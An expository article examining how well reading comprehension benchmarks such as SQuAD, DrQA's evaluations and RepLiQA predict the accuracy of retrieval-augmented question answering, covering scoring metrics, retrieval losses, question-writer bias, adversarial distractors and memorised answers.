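# Reading Comprehension Tests as a Stand-in for the Quality of Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering

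## What a reading comprehension test measures and why it is used to judge RAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions from a collection of documents. A search component finds relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the method under that name. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) found 128 studies of it that had met a fairly high citation threshold by May 2025. A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which goes out of date and doesn't include a company's internal files. With a search component, the same model can answer from a document updated this morning.

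The quality of a RAG system is hard to judge because a wrong answer may come from a failed search or from a model that misread a good passage, and the user sees only the wrong answer. Evaluators often avoid this problem by leaving out the search. They give the model a passage that contains the answer, ask the question and check the reply. Researchers were using this kind of test, called a machine reading comprehension test, well before 2020, and a high score now often serves as evidence that a model will do well in a RAG system. The strength of that evidence depends on what the test measures and on what happens in the parts of the system it leaves out.

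### One paragraph, one question

*On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) defines machine reading comprehension as the task of evaluating how well a machine understands a passage of text, and defends question answering as the way to do it. The best-known test of this type is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles.

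One of its paragraphs, from the article on the Ottoman Empire, states that at the beginning of the 17th century "the empire contained 32 provinces and numerous vassal states". The question is how many provinces the empire contained in the 17th century, and the reference answer is 32. A model taking the test receives the paragraph and the question and has to return the number.

Crowdworkers wrote all 107,785 question-answer pairs. Each worker saw one paragraph, had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The interface disabled copying and prompted workers to use their own words, so that a model could not succeed just by matching strings between question and paragraph. At least two more people then answered every question in the development and test portions, which let Rajpurkar and colleagues measure human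 performance.

Gardner and colleagues warn that surface cues in a question can let a model answer it without the reasoning its author intended. In the Ottoman item, for example, 32 is the only number in the paragraph apart from the "17th" that also appears in the question, so a program that returned any number from the paragraph that was not in the question would get full marks.

### What the test leaves out

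A RAG system has four parts: a collection, a retriever, the retrieved passages, and a reader. In Lewis and colleagues' system, the collection was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The retriever turned every chunk into a vector (a list of numbers) ahead of time. It then turned each incoming question into a vector and returned the chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. The reader was a pretrained language model with 400 million parameters. It received the question joined to a retrieved chunk, and the system combined the probabilities that the reader gave each answer across the top chunks.

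Most writing on RAG calls this last part the generator. The term "reader" comes from older work on question answering, above all *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system made up of a Document Retriever and a Document Reader. The two sets of terms describe much the same system, and Brown and colleagues complain that the literature uses them interchangeably.

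*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAG pipeline as two functions. The retriever R takes a search query x, which a smaller model may have derived from the user's question q, and returns a set of chunks, C = R(x). The reader G takes an instruction τ, the question and the chunks, and returns the answer, y = G(τ, q, C). C usually includes both chunks that contain evidence and chunks that do not (distractors), and it may not include all the available evidence.

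A reading comprehension test keeps the generator G and removes the retriever R. The test's makers choose the context C by hand. In SQuAD, C is a single paragraph, the gold passage, that they know contains the answer. In 2017, Chen and colleagues objected that reading datasets assume somebody has already found the relevant text, which they called unrealistic for a system that must answer from a whole encyclopedia.

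### Scoring a reply

Because the answer to a SQuAD question is a stretch of the passage, a short program can grade it. Rajpurkar and colleagues used two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if what remains of the reply is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply). If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1, then averages over questions.

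Many later evaluations also measure answer inclusion. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) defines this as whether any reference answer, after the same clean-up, appears anywhere in the reply.

Suppose a model answers the Ottoman question with "The empire contained 32 provinces". Without the article, four words remain, and one of them matches the reference. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/1, so F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4. Exact match is 0 and inclusion is 1. The same arithmetic on a few other replies brings out the habits of each score:

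| Reply | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | yes | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| The empire contained 32 provinces | yes | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Thirty-two | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The empire did not contain 32 provinces | no | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

The choice of metric can change a result greatly. Repantis and colleagues gave Phi-2, a small open model, SQuAD questions with the right excerpt placed among 19 distractors. Its accuracy was 24.5% by exact match and 70.0% by answer inclusion on the same replies. Even people score below 100%. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human answer against the others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. The mismatches were mostly over inessential words, such as whether to write "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough".

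Mehta, Ojo and Curry, in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, point out that string scores like these mainly capture overlap in wording. For that reason, evaluators have turned to LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, but the grade then depends on which judge they pick. Scores that compare texts by learned word vectors are not a safe alternative either. In Mehta and colleagues' tests, BERTScore, the best known of these, did well overall but failed badly when a reply changed a number or flipped a negation, which are the errors that matter in the Ottoman item.

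All these scores measure correctness, which means agreement with the reference answer in a test and with the facts elsewhere. Faithfulness, or groundedness, is the degree to which the supplied text supports the answer. A model that ignored the paragraph and remembered the 32 from training would be correct but not faithful.

### No passage, the right passage, or whatever the search finds

An evaluator can put the same question to the same model in three ways. In a closed-book test, the model gets no passage and has to answer from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retained from training. In a gold-passage test, it gets the text that contains the answer. In an end-to-end test, it gets what the retriever found. The gap between closed-book and gold-passage scores shows how much the text helps, and the gap between gold-passage and end-to-end scores shows how much is lost by relying on the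 retriever.

*MoNaCo* (2025) ran all three tests on questions that require evidence from dozens of documents. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B both gained about 10 points of F1 when they received all the gold documents instead of none. When they received documents that BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, had retrieved from an index of 80 million, both fell sharply below their closed-book scores, although the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant documents. A model can therefore do worse with poor passages than with none. *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation* (2024) treats the closed-book and gold-passage set-ups as lower and upper bounds on the quality of the information a model can receive, but the scores need not fall in the same order.

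### Why evaluators use reading tests anyway

Reading tests are used to judge RAG mainly because they isolate the reader, the language model that answers from the documents. Tan, Jiao and colleagues, in *PRGB Benchmark*, argue that most RAG benchmarks score the whole system and seldom assess what the language model contributes. That contribution matters to a developer who already has a search component and is choosing between two models. Itai and colleagues built LIT-RAGBench to test the reader independently of retrieval quality, using 114 questions about invented companies and products, with the documents supplied. No model they tested scored above 90%. They offer the score as a metric for choosing models in practical RAG deployments, which is a direct inference from reading score to system quality.

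Reading tests are also cheap. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) spent about 5,000 dollars running 18 models through one in *RepLiQA*, which lists RAG among the practical uses of reading comprehension. Testers don't have to build or maintain an index, or pay anyone to judge whether retrieved passages are relevant.

Reading comprehension tests are also repeatable. Each model gets the same paragraph, so a difference between two scores comes from the models and their prompts. An end-to-end score can also change when someone adds documents to the collection, changes the chunk length or swaps the retriever. Repantis and colleagues give this kind of reason for running small open readers on SQuAD, which they call a "simple, reproducible testbed" but do not present as representative of all RAG systems. The test answers are also known in advance, unlike the answers to questions that real users have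 just typed.

Finally, Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues (2024), in *CLAPNQ*, describe RAG as including both machine reading comprehension and information retrieval. If so, a reading test measures one component of the system, and the remaining problem is to work out how the score for that component relates to the accuracy of the whole.

### From the reader's score to the system's accuracy

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the supplied text as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer does not have to be true, and the definition does not mention a reference answer, so an evaluator can apply it to any question and any set of passages.

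For every question that reaches a RAG system, the retrieved passages are either sufficient or insufficient. A correct answer therefore arises in one of two ways that exclude each other, and the chance of a correct answer is the sum of the chances of the two. Each of those is the probability of the retrieval outcome times the probability that the reader answers correctly given that outcome:

P(correct) = P(sufficient) × P(correct given sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(correct given insufficient)

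This is the law of total probability, so it requires no assumptions about RAG and holds for any system and any way of marking answers.

If a system's retriever supplies sufficient passages for 70% of questions, and its reader correctly answers 90% of those questions and 20% of the rest, the system's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A perfectly accurate reading comprehension test would give this reader a score of 90%, but the system's users would get correct answers 69% of the time.

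The reading test estimates one of the three independent quantities, P(correct given sufficient). If the reading score is 90% and retrieval finds sufficient passages for 70% of questions, the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how often the reader is correct when retrieval fails. A reader with a lower reading score can therefore be more accurate in the full system. With the same retriever, a second reader that scores 85% on sufficient passages and 40% on insufficient ones reaches 0.595 + 0.12, or 71.5%, which beats the first reader if the first scores below about 28% on insufficient passages. With retrieval at 70%, a reader can make up a five-point deficit in reading score by being about 12 points better on the remaining questions. With retrieval at 95%, it would have to be 95 points better, so the reading score almost entirely determines accuracy when retrieval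 nearly always succeeds.

The second product in the formula is seldom zero. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. *RARE* (2026), a framework for evaluating retrieval, names three determinants of end-to-end accuracy: the quality of retrieval, how well the reader uses the retrieved passages, and the reader's parametric knowledge. Retrieval added between 7 and 33 points to closed-book accuracy, depending on the subject area, and added most where the models had the least parametric knowledge. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) multiplies the chance that the retriever returns the right passages by the chance that the model answers correctly from them, and compares the result with the model's unaided accuracy. If the unaided accuracy is high enough, imperfect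 retrieval makes the answers worse.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, give the identity its fullest form. They separate a wrong answer from an abstention, in which the model declines to answer, and they estimate every term for 27 combinations of retriever, reader and dataset. The table below uses their figures for three readers on Natural Questions. All three worked with the same vector-based retriever, which found the required passage for 34.7% of questions. The two middle columns come from multiplying each reader's rate of answering by its accuracy when it did answer.

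| Reader | Correct when the passage was found | Correct when it was not | Correct overall | Declined to answer | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 40% | 15% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Gemma3 12B | 47% | 12% | 24.2% | 25.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46% | 12% | 24.3% | 35.5% | 40% |

Apertus is clearly the weakest of the three on the reading term, but they are level end to end because Apertus almost never declines to answer and gets some questions right by luck or memory when the search has failed. A user would still notice the difference, since Apertus gave a wrong answer to nearly three questions in four and Qwen3.5 to two in five. Accuracy does not distinguish a wrong answer from an "I don't know", so von Däniken and colleagues also report how often each reader answered correctly when the passage was there and abstained when it was not. Apertus did this for 16% of questions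 and Qwen3.5 for 50%. Their retrieval figures are probably somewhat higher than in real use, because the collection held only paragraphs from documents relevant to the sampled questions, about 1.7 million paragraphs.

*A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) tested language models in combustion science. Its retriever missed the right segment for 56.3% of questions, even though the collection had only 2,982 segments and held all the answers. Accuracy was about 70% after a hit and about 50% after a miss, or roughly 59% overall when weighted by the hit and miss rates. Even after a hit, accuracy was 17 points below the study's theoretical upper bound. The study attributes this gap to contamination, meaning that the retriever returned other segments along with the right one.

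A reading comprehension test estimates only P(correct given sufficient), the probability of a correct answer when the input contains enough information to answer. In a working system, this is an average over whatever sufficient inputs the retriever produces, such as several chunks, perhaps cut in awkward places, with the evidence somewhere among them. The test instead estimates it from a single paragraph on the right subject, which is unusually clean input.

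### Seven conditions

A reading score can stand for the quality of a whole RAG system only if seven conditions hold for the system, the documents and the people who ask the questions.

1. The questions resemble users' questions, in subject and difficulty and also in how much they leave unsaid.
2. Right answers come from the passage. A model that replies "32" has found the number in the paragraph and would have replied "30" if the paragraph had said 30.
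3. The passage is true. The test rewards agreement with the text, while a user who asks about Ottoman provinces wants to know how many there were.
4. The passage holds the answer. A gold-passage test supplies a paragraph that answers the question every time, so its score contains no information about what the reader does with one that doesn't.
5. One clean passage reads like many mixed ones: the reader does as well with ten retrieved chunks, most of them distractors, as with the gold paragraph alone.
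6. Retrieval is not the limit. P(sufficient) is close enough to 1 that the reader settles how accurate the system is.
7. Matching a short reference is what users want, so that a reply which scores well against "32" is also one that serves the person who asked, and a longer, qualified or sourced answer would be no better.

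## DrQA and the SQuAD reader that had to search Wikipedia

In 2017 Chen and colleagues built DrQA, a system that answered factual questions by searching all of English Wikipedia. They also tested its reader on SQuAD in the usual way, with the right paragraph supplied. The Wikipedia and SQuAD tests used the same 10,570 questions and almost the same reader, so DrQA is a good first case for comparing a reading score with the accuracy of a whole system. The answer exactly matched a reference answer on 69.5% of questions when the reader was given the right paragraph, and on 27.1% when DrQA had to find the text itself.

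### How DrQA searched and read

DrQA searched a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia containing 5,075,182 articles in plain text. Its retriever used no machine learning. It turned each article and each question into a list of counts weighted by TF-IDF, which gives a term more weight if it is frequent in the article and rare in the collection. The best version counted bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) as well as single words, so that word order had some influence. Wikipedia contains a huge number of different bigrams, so a hash function assigned each to one of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) slots to keep the table a fixed size. The retriever returned the five articles whose weighted counts were closest to the question's.

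The reader was a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes text word by word and carries information along as it goes. This one had three layers and ran over each paragraph in both directions. For every word in the paragraph it received a pretrained word vector and some extra features: whether the word also occurred in the question, its part of speech, whether it was a name, how frequent it was, and a blend of the question's word vectors weighted towards the ones most similar to it. The output was a vector p_i for each word i of the paragraph. Another network condensed the question into a single vector q. Two matrices learned in training, W_s and W_e, then scored each word as the possible start or end of the answer:

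P_start(i) ∝ exp(p_i W_s q)

P_end(i) ∝ exp(p_i W_e q)

The reader returned the span from word i to word j that had the largest product P_start(i) × P_end(j), with j at most 15 words after i. It could only copy text from the page.

The reader processed each paragraph of the five articles separately. Probabilities that add up to 1 within each paragraph can't be compared across paragraphs, so Chen and colleagues left out the normalisation and picked the stretch of text with the highest raw score in any paragraph.

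On SQuAD's hidden test set, DrQA's reader scored 70.0% exact match and 79.0% F1, above every result published by early 2017.

### A forecast that was wrong by half

The retriever looked good too. For 77.8% of the SQuAD questions, the reference answer appeared somewhere in the five articles it returned, against 62.7% for Wikipedia's own search engine. Someone who had only the two component scores would naturally multiply them:

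0.778 × 69.5 = 54.1

The real figure, 27.1, is half of that.

This forecast leaves out correct answers given after a failed search, but DrQA had none because its reader could only copy text from the five retrieved pages. So when the pages contained the answer, the reader's accuracy was 27.1 / 0.778 = 34.8%, half its score on the reading test. The retriever found the answer string for about 8,200 questions, and the reader got about 2,900 of them right.

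Chen and colleagues also took a measurement between the two extremes, in which they gave the reader the right article without telling it which paragraph to look at. Exact match was 49.4%. With that figure the loss can be split into stages:

| What the reader had | Exact match | Points lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The right paragraph | 69.5 | |
| The right article | 49.4 | 20.1 |
| The right article, if the search succeeded 77.8% of the time (calculated) | 38.4 | 11.0 |
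| Five retrieved articles (observed) | 27.1 | 11.3 |

Failed searches explain about 11 of the 42 missing points. The largest loss came from giving the reader a longer text on the right subject, with no search involved.

The reader in the full-Wikipedia runs lacked the part-of-speech, name and frequency features, and it no longer matched words by their dictionary forms. These omissions can't account for much of the gap. In the paragraph test, removing the first group of features lowered F1 by 0.8 points, and removing every exact-match feature lowered it by 1.5. Chen and colleagues also reported that the missing features did not improve results on the full Wikipedia.

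### Why the reader failed on pages that held the answer

One problem with the 77.8% is that it counts a search as successful if the reference string occurs anywhere on the retrieved pages, and short answers can occur in text that doesn't answer the question. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about how many districts Alabama has, where the answer is seven. One Wikipedia passage states that Alabama has seven congressional districts. Another lists Alabama among seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. A string check accepts both passages, though only the first answers the question.

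*Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) cites an estimate of how common this is in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with web documents that contain the answer string. Annotators judged that only 75.4% of the pairs held enough evidence to answer the question. If the same rate applied to DrQA's pages, the forecast would become 0.778 × 0.754 × 49.4, or about 29, which is close to the observed 27.1. Some of that agreement is luck, because the 75.4% comes from a different dataset and describes single documents, whereas any of DrQA's five pages could hold the evidence, and the 49.4 comes from a test in which the reader was given only the right article.

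The reader was also bad at choosing between paragraphs. Chen and colleagues attributed many of its errors to "highly topical sentences", which are on the right subject but do not answer the question. A SQuAD article contains many such sentences because it is on average 40 times as long as one of its paragraphs. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* attributes the weakness to training. A reader trained only on paragraphs known to contain an answer can succeed by picking the phrase that best fits the expected type of answer. When asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, one such reader gave a lower confidence score to the correct "1,100" than to "1,160,000", an area in square miles from another paragraph.

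DrQA's reader was not trained to make its scores comparable across paragraphs. During training, the probability of a candidate i with score s_i is exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), where the sum covers only the candidates in that paragraph. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c), so the probabilities don't change. A reader could therefore give high scores throughout one paragraph and low scores throughout the next with no increase in training loss, which would make DrQA's method of taking the highest raw score across paragraphs unreliable.

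*Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* retrained the reader by normalizing its answer scores across several paragraphs from the same article, including some without the answer. This made almost no difference on the ordinary SQuAD test, where exact match was 71.2% with the change and 71.6% without it. On whole articles, the unmodified reader started to get worse once it had more than two paragraphs to choose from. The retrained reader held up as the number grew and reached 59.1% on the kind of article-level test where DrQA had scored about 49%. The ordinary SQuAD scores were therefore nearly equal, and slightly favored the reader that was much worse on whole articles.

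*Weaver* (Raison, Mazaré and colleagues, 2018) extended this to all of Wikipedia. It kept DrQA's retriever and replaced the reader with one trained on text from whole articles. It beat DrQA by 4.6 points on single paragraphs (74.1% against 69.5%) and by 15.2 points on all of Wikipedia (42.3% against 27.1%). Some of the larger gain came from giving the reader up to 25 articles per question, whereas DrQA's accuracy had peaked at 10. The paper also upgraded DrQA's own reader with newer word vectors and had it read each article as one continuous text. This version got 64.7% on the right article after training on full articles, and 39.5% on all of Wikipedia. That closes nearly half the gap between DrQA's accuracy and the naive forecast, without a better search.

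Chen and colleagues blamed a large part of the drop on the questions. SQuAD's crowdworkers had a specific paragraph in front of them, and some of their questions make little sense without it. To measure this, *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* sorted 500 random SQuAD questions by hand. It found that 67.4% could stand alone and 22.6% needed the article's title, like "What individual is the school named after?" from the article on Harvard University. The remaining 10%, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", needed the paragraph itself.

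Given these proportions, ambiguity can explain only part of the loss. When the reader has the right article, just the last 10% of questions are unclear. Getting all of them wrong would lower the score by about 7 points, but the observed loss at that stage was 20. Ambiguity matters more in the full search, where nearly a third of the questions lack something the retriever needs.

DrQA's results on other question sets show the same pattern. CuratedTREC consists of real queries from sources such as search-engine logs, asked by people who had no paragraph in front of them. The retriever found the answer string for 86.0% of these questions, better than on SQuAD, yet the SQuAD-trained reader answered only 19.7% correctly, and 25.4% after training on several datasets. But strict marking lowers these figures considerably. Raison and colleagues found that their own SQuAD-trained reader scored 21.3%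 on CuratedTREC when its whole reply had to match the reference pattern, and 39.2% when the pattern only had to occur within the reply, as the dataset's creators intended. Even 39.2% is less than half the retriever's 86.0%.

### Who wrote the question

Lee and colleagues explained more generally why SQuAD questions give odd results in a search, by considering what the writer of each question already knew. SQuAD's writers had both the answer and the passage in front of them. TriviaQA's writers knew the answer but were not working from a given passage. The people who wrote the questions in Natural Questions, WebQuestions (which comes from Google's query suggestions) and CuratedTREC were looking for something they did not know.

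People who know the answer tend to put hints in the question. One TriviaQA item asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood and adds that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which nobody would need to type into a search engine. People who have the passage open also borrow its words. One SQuAD question asks which "other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide", a phrase that is obscure to most readers but easy for a keyword search to match. By contrast, Natural Questions has items like "What does the zip in zip code stand for?"

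Lee and colleagues tested whether this affects retrieval by giving the same type of reader two search methods, the keyword method BM25 and their own system, ORQA, which learned to search. Like the retriever of Lewis and colleagues, ORQA matched questions to passages by their vectors. It used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each of 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text into a vector of 128 numbers. To pretrain it, they removed a sentence from its surrounding text and had the model pick that text from a batch of candidates. They left the sentence in place one time in ten so that the model would also learn that shared words are useful.

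*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) repeated the comparison with a different learned retriever, DPR, trained directly on pairs of questions and passages. The table gives both studies' end-to-end exact match scores on the test questions. The studies used different readers, so the two methods can be compared fairly only within each study.

| Questions | What the writer had | BM25, 2019 | ORQA, 2019 | BM25, 2020 | DPR, 2020 |
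|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | neither answer nor passage | 26.5 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| WebQuestions | neither answer nor passage | 17.7 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| CuratedTREC | neither answer nor passage | 21.3 | 30.1 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| TriviaQA | the answer | 47.1 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| SQuAD | the answer and the passage | 33.2 | 20.2 | 38.1 | 29.8 |

In 2019, learned search beat keyword search by 7 to 19 points on the three datasets whose questions came from people who wanted to know the answer, but lost on the two whose question writers already knew it. Individual answers show why. When asked for the number of senators per US state, the keyword system, BM25, returned 56 from a passage about the Georgia constitution that contained many words matching the question. The learned system, ORQA, found a passage on the US Senate and answered two. ORQA was weaker on exact names.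 When asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, it gave the date of an earlier book in the series, while BM25 answered correctly.

The 2020 results break the pattern for TriviaQA, where DPR beat BM25 by 4.4 points. A question writer merely knowing the answer does not seem to bias the test much. SQuAD still favoured BM25 by a wide margin, for two possible reasons. Its questions overlap in wording with the passages, and they all come from 536 articles, so a retriever trained on them sees a very skewed sample of Wikipedia. ORQA's score fell from 26.5% on the development questions to 20.2% on the test questions. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to this skew, so they urge researchers to stop training and evaluating end-to-end systems on SQuAD.

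Later work gives more support to the wording explanation. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) trained a vector-based retriever to imitate BM25's word matching. On SQuAD, this retriever found the answer within its top 100 passages 13.6 percentage points more often than the best earlier vector-based retriever. The skew in SQuAD's articles had not changed.

Questions written with the passage open can borrow its words, which makes the passage easier to find, but they can also leave out context needed to find it. DrQA's keyword-based retriever benefited from the borrowed words, so its 77.8% was probably higher than a similar retriever would score on questions from people who had never seen the text. A language model that writes test questions from a document also works directly from the text, as SQuAD's crowdworkers did.

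The choice of test questions can also change which retriever a team picks. In 2019, a team would have picked BM25 if it tested on SQuAD, where BM25 led ORQA by 13 points, but ORQA if it tested on Natural Questions, where ORQA led by 7. If the team's users typed questions into a search box, the SQuAD result would have misled it.

### What the 69.5 was made of

The reading score was itself a doubtful measure of reading. DrQA's reader relied heavily on words shared between question and passage. When Chen and colleagues removed both features that compared the two texts, F1 on SQuAD fell from 78.8 to 59.4, although removing either one alone lowered it by only 1.5 points. A reader can do fairly well on SQuAD by finding the sentence most like the question and taking a phrase of the right type from it.

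In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) built a test to expose this habit. They added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program swapped names, numbers or adjectives in the question for similar or opposite ones, invented an answer of the same type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

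One of their paragraphs is about the quarterbacks Peyton Manning and John Elway, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A leading model changed its answer from Elway, which is correct, to Jeff Dean when they added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

Jia and Liang tried adding up to five different sentences per question and kept whichever lowered the model's score most. Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's average F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same worst-case rule, mostly through ordinary slips unrelated to the added sentence. With a single sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2 and the models mostly scored between 40 and 56. The ranking of the models also changed. A version of Mnemonic Reader scored 78.5 on ordinary SQuAD, slightly below another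 model's 80.0, but with the added sentences it scored 46.6 and the other model 34.2.

The added sentences artificially reproduce a problem DrQA faced with full Wikipedia articles, which contain many sentences that share words with the question but answer something else. The ordinary SQuAD paragraph is too short to contain many. Among the questions that one leading model still answered correctly after the addition, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Word overlap was helping on the original test, and SQuAD's way of collecting questions had produced a lot of it.

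Retraining helped less than it first appeared to. When Jia and Liang trained a model on paragraphs with such sentences, its F1 on the test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the set of invented answers, and the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that models given only the question or only the passage did surprisingly well on some popular tests. In the Children's Book Test, where the model fills in a missing word after reading 20 sentences of a story, a model without the story did slightly better on verbs and prepositions than the same model with it. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a synthetic test set, models that saw only the passage were right more than half the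 time.

SQuAD did well in Kaushik and Lipton's tests. The model they used got 70.7% exact match with real questions and passages, 10.9% with real passages and mismatched questions, and 0.6% with real questions and scrambled passages. They called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

The two studies are compatible. SQuAD models of that period needed both the question and the passage, but often did little more than match words between them. Baselines that hide one of the texts cannot detect a shortcut that uses both. The 0.6% is also specific to models of that period, which had only random words to copy from in the scrambled passages. A current language model asked the same questions without a passage can draw on whatever it has memorized from Wikipedia.

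### How present readers differ

None of these numbers should be applied to a RAG system built today. DrQA's reader learned from 87,599 SQuAD examples, starting with pretrained word vectors. It could only copy answers from the text, and it scored each paragraph separately. A current reader writes its own answer and can be right even when the search fails. It usually takes all the retrieved passages in one input, so it has no separate paragraph scores to compare.

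Added sentences that echo the question are also less of a threat. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report that a model with only 110 million parameters scored 89.89% exact match on Jia and Liang's type of item, against 90.73% on ordinary SQuAD. But they had included adversarial examples in its training, so the old worry that a model learns to handle only one particular trick applies here too. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that large language models mostly ignore misleading word overlap without such training.

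In the same study, invented paragraphs that formed a plausible but wrong chain of facts still misled the models, cutting F1 by up to 45% in relative terms. GPT-4 was among the models affected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports substantially lower scores on adversarial question answering than on ordinary SQuAD, for models of up to 405 billion parameters. Its adversarial tests include Jia and Liang's and a later set that people wrote specifically to defeat the models of the time, so the gap can't be attributed only to added sentences. These models are now more than two years old, so judging how current readers handle many similar passages requires newer tests.

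Unclear questions are still a problem for better readers, and real users ask them too. *AmbigQA* (2020) found that more than half of the development and test questions in Natural Questions, which Lee and colleagues had used as their model of genuine curiosity, had more than one valid question-answer pair. Annotators often noticed the ambiguity only after looking up the subject on Wikipedia. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested recent language models on this material, including 575 ambiguous questions that break down into 2,460 more specific ones. Retrieved text improved the answers to both clear and ambiguous questions, but the models generally did better on the clear ones with or without it. A reading test mostly avoids this difficulty because the paragraph it supplies usually fits only one of the possible meanings.

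## RepLiQA and answers that come from memory

DrQA's reader could only copy words from the text it was given, so its correct answers on SQuAD had to come from the paragraph. A current language model was probably trained on the same Wikipedia paragraphs, and its answer counts as correct whether it takes it from the paragraph or recalls it from training. A score that includes recalled answers overstates how well the model will do with passages that weren't in its training data, such as a company's internal files.

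Monteiro and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow built RepLiQA so that scores would not reflect answers a model had memorized. It consists of 17,954 invented documents and 89,770 questions about them.

### How ServiceNow built it

ServiceNow hired a data annotation company, which had 80 to 90 writers produce documents of about 1,000 words each. The documents cover 17 topics, including company policies, regional cooking and cybersecurity news. The writers used tools such as random name generators to avoid real people and places. One article describes a ransomware attack on a "Greenfield University" in October 2023.

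Other workers wrote five questions per document from an automatic summary, without seeing the document. As a result, about 20% of the questions have no answer in the text, and the correct reply to those is "unanswerable". Working from summaries also kept the question writers further from the passage's wording than SQuAD's crowdworkers had been. The RepLiQA writers were told to name the subject of each question ("Where was John Smith born?", not "Where was he born?") so that the questions would also work in a search. A third group then answered the questions from the full document and marked the paragraph containing each answer.

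ServiceNow released the documents in five batches between June 2024 and June 2025, so that the newest batch would always be too recent for existing models to have trained on. Because the batches are random samples of the same material, a model that has trained on none of them should score about the same on each. Monteiro and colleagues define the "leakage gap" as a model's score on the first batch minus its score on the latest one. A positive gap suggests that the model trained on the first batch.

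This check became unreliable in June 2025, when the last batch was made public. A model trained since then may have learned all five batches, and its gap would then be close to zero, just like that of a model that had learned none. Models could memorize any published test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

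### The same models with and without the passage

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on the first batch, and 16 of them also on TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia passages. Their main score was recall, one of the two components of token F1. All 16 had lower recall on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA. Cohere's Command R+ fell from 86.5% to 46.4%, while Claude 3 Sonnet had the smallest drop, from 75.4% to 66.5%.

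They then gave six of the models the questions with no passage at all.

| Recall (%) | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, closed-book | RepLiQA, with passage | RepLiQA, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
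| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |

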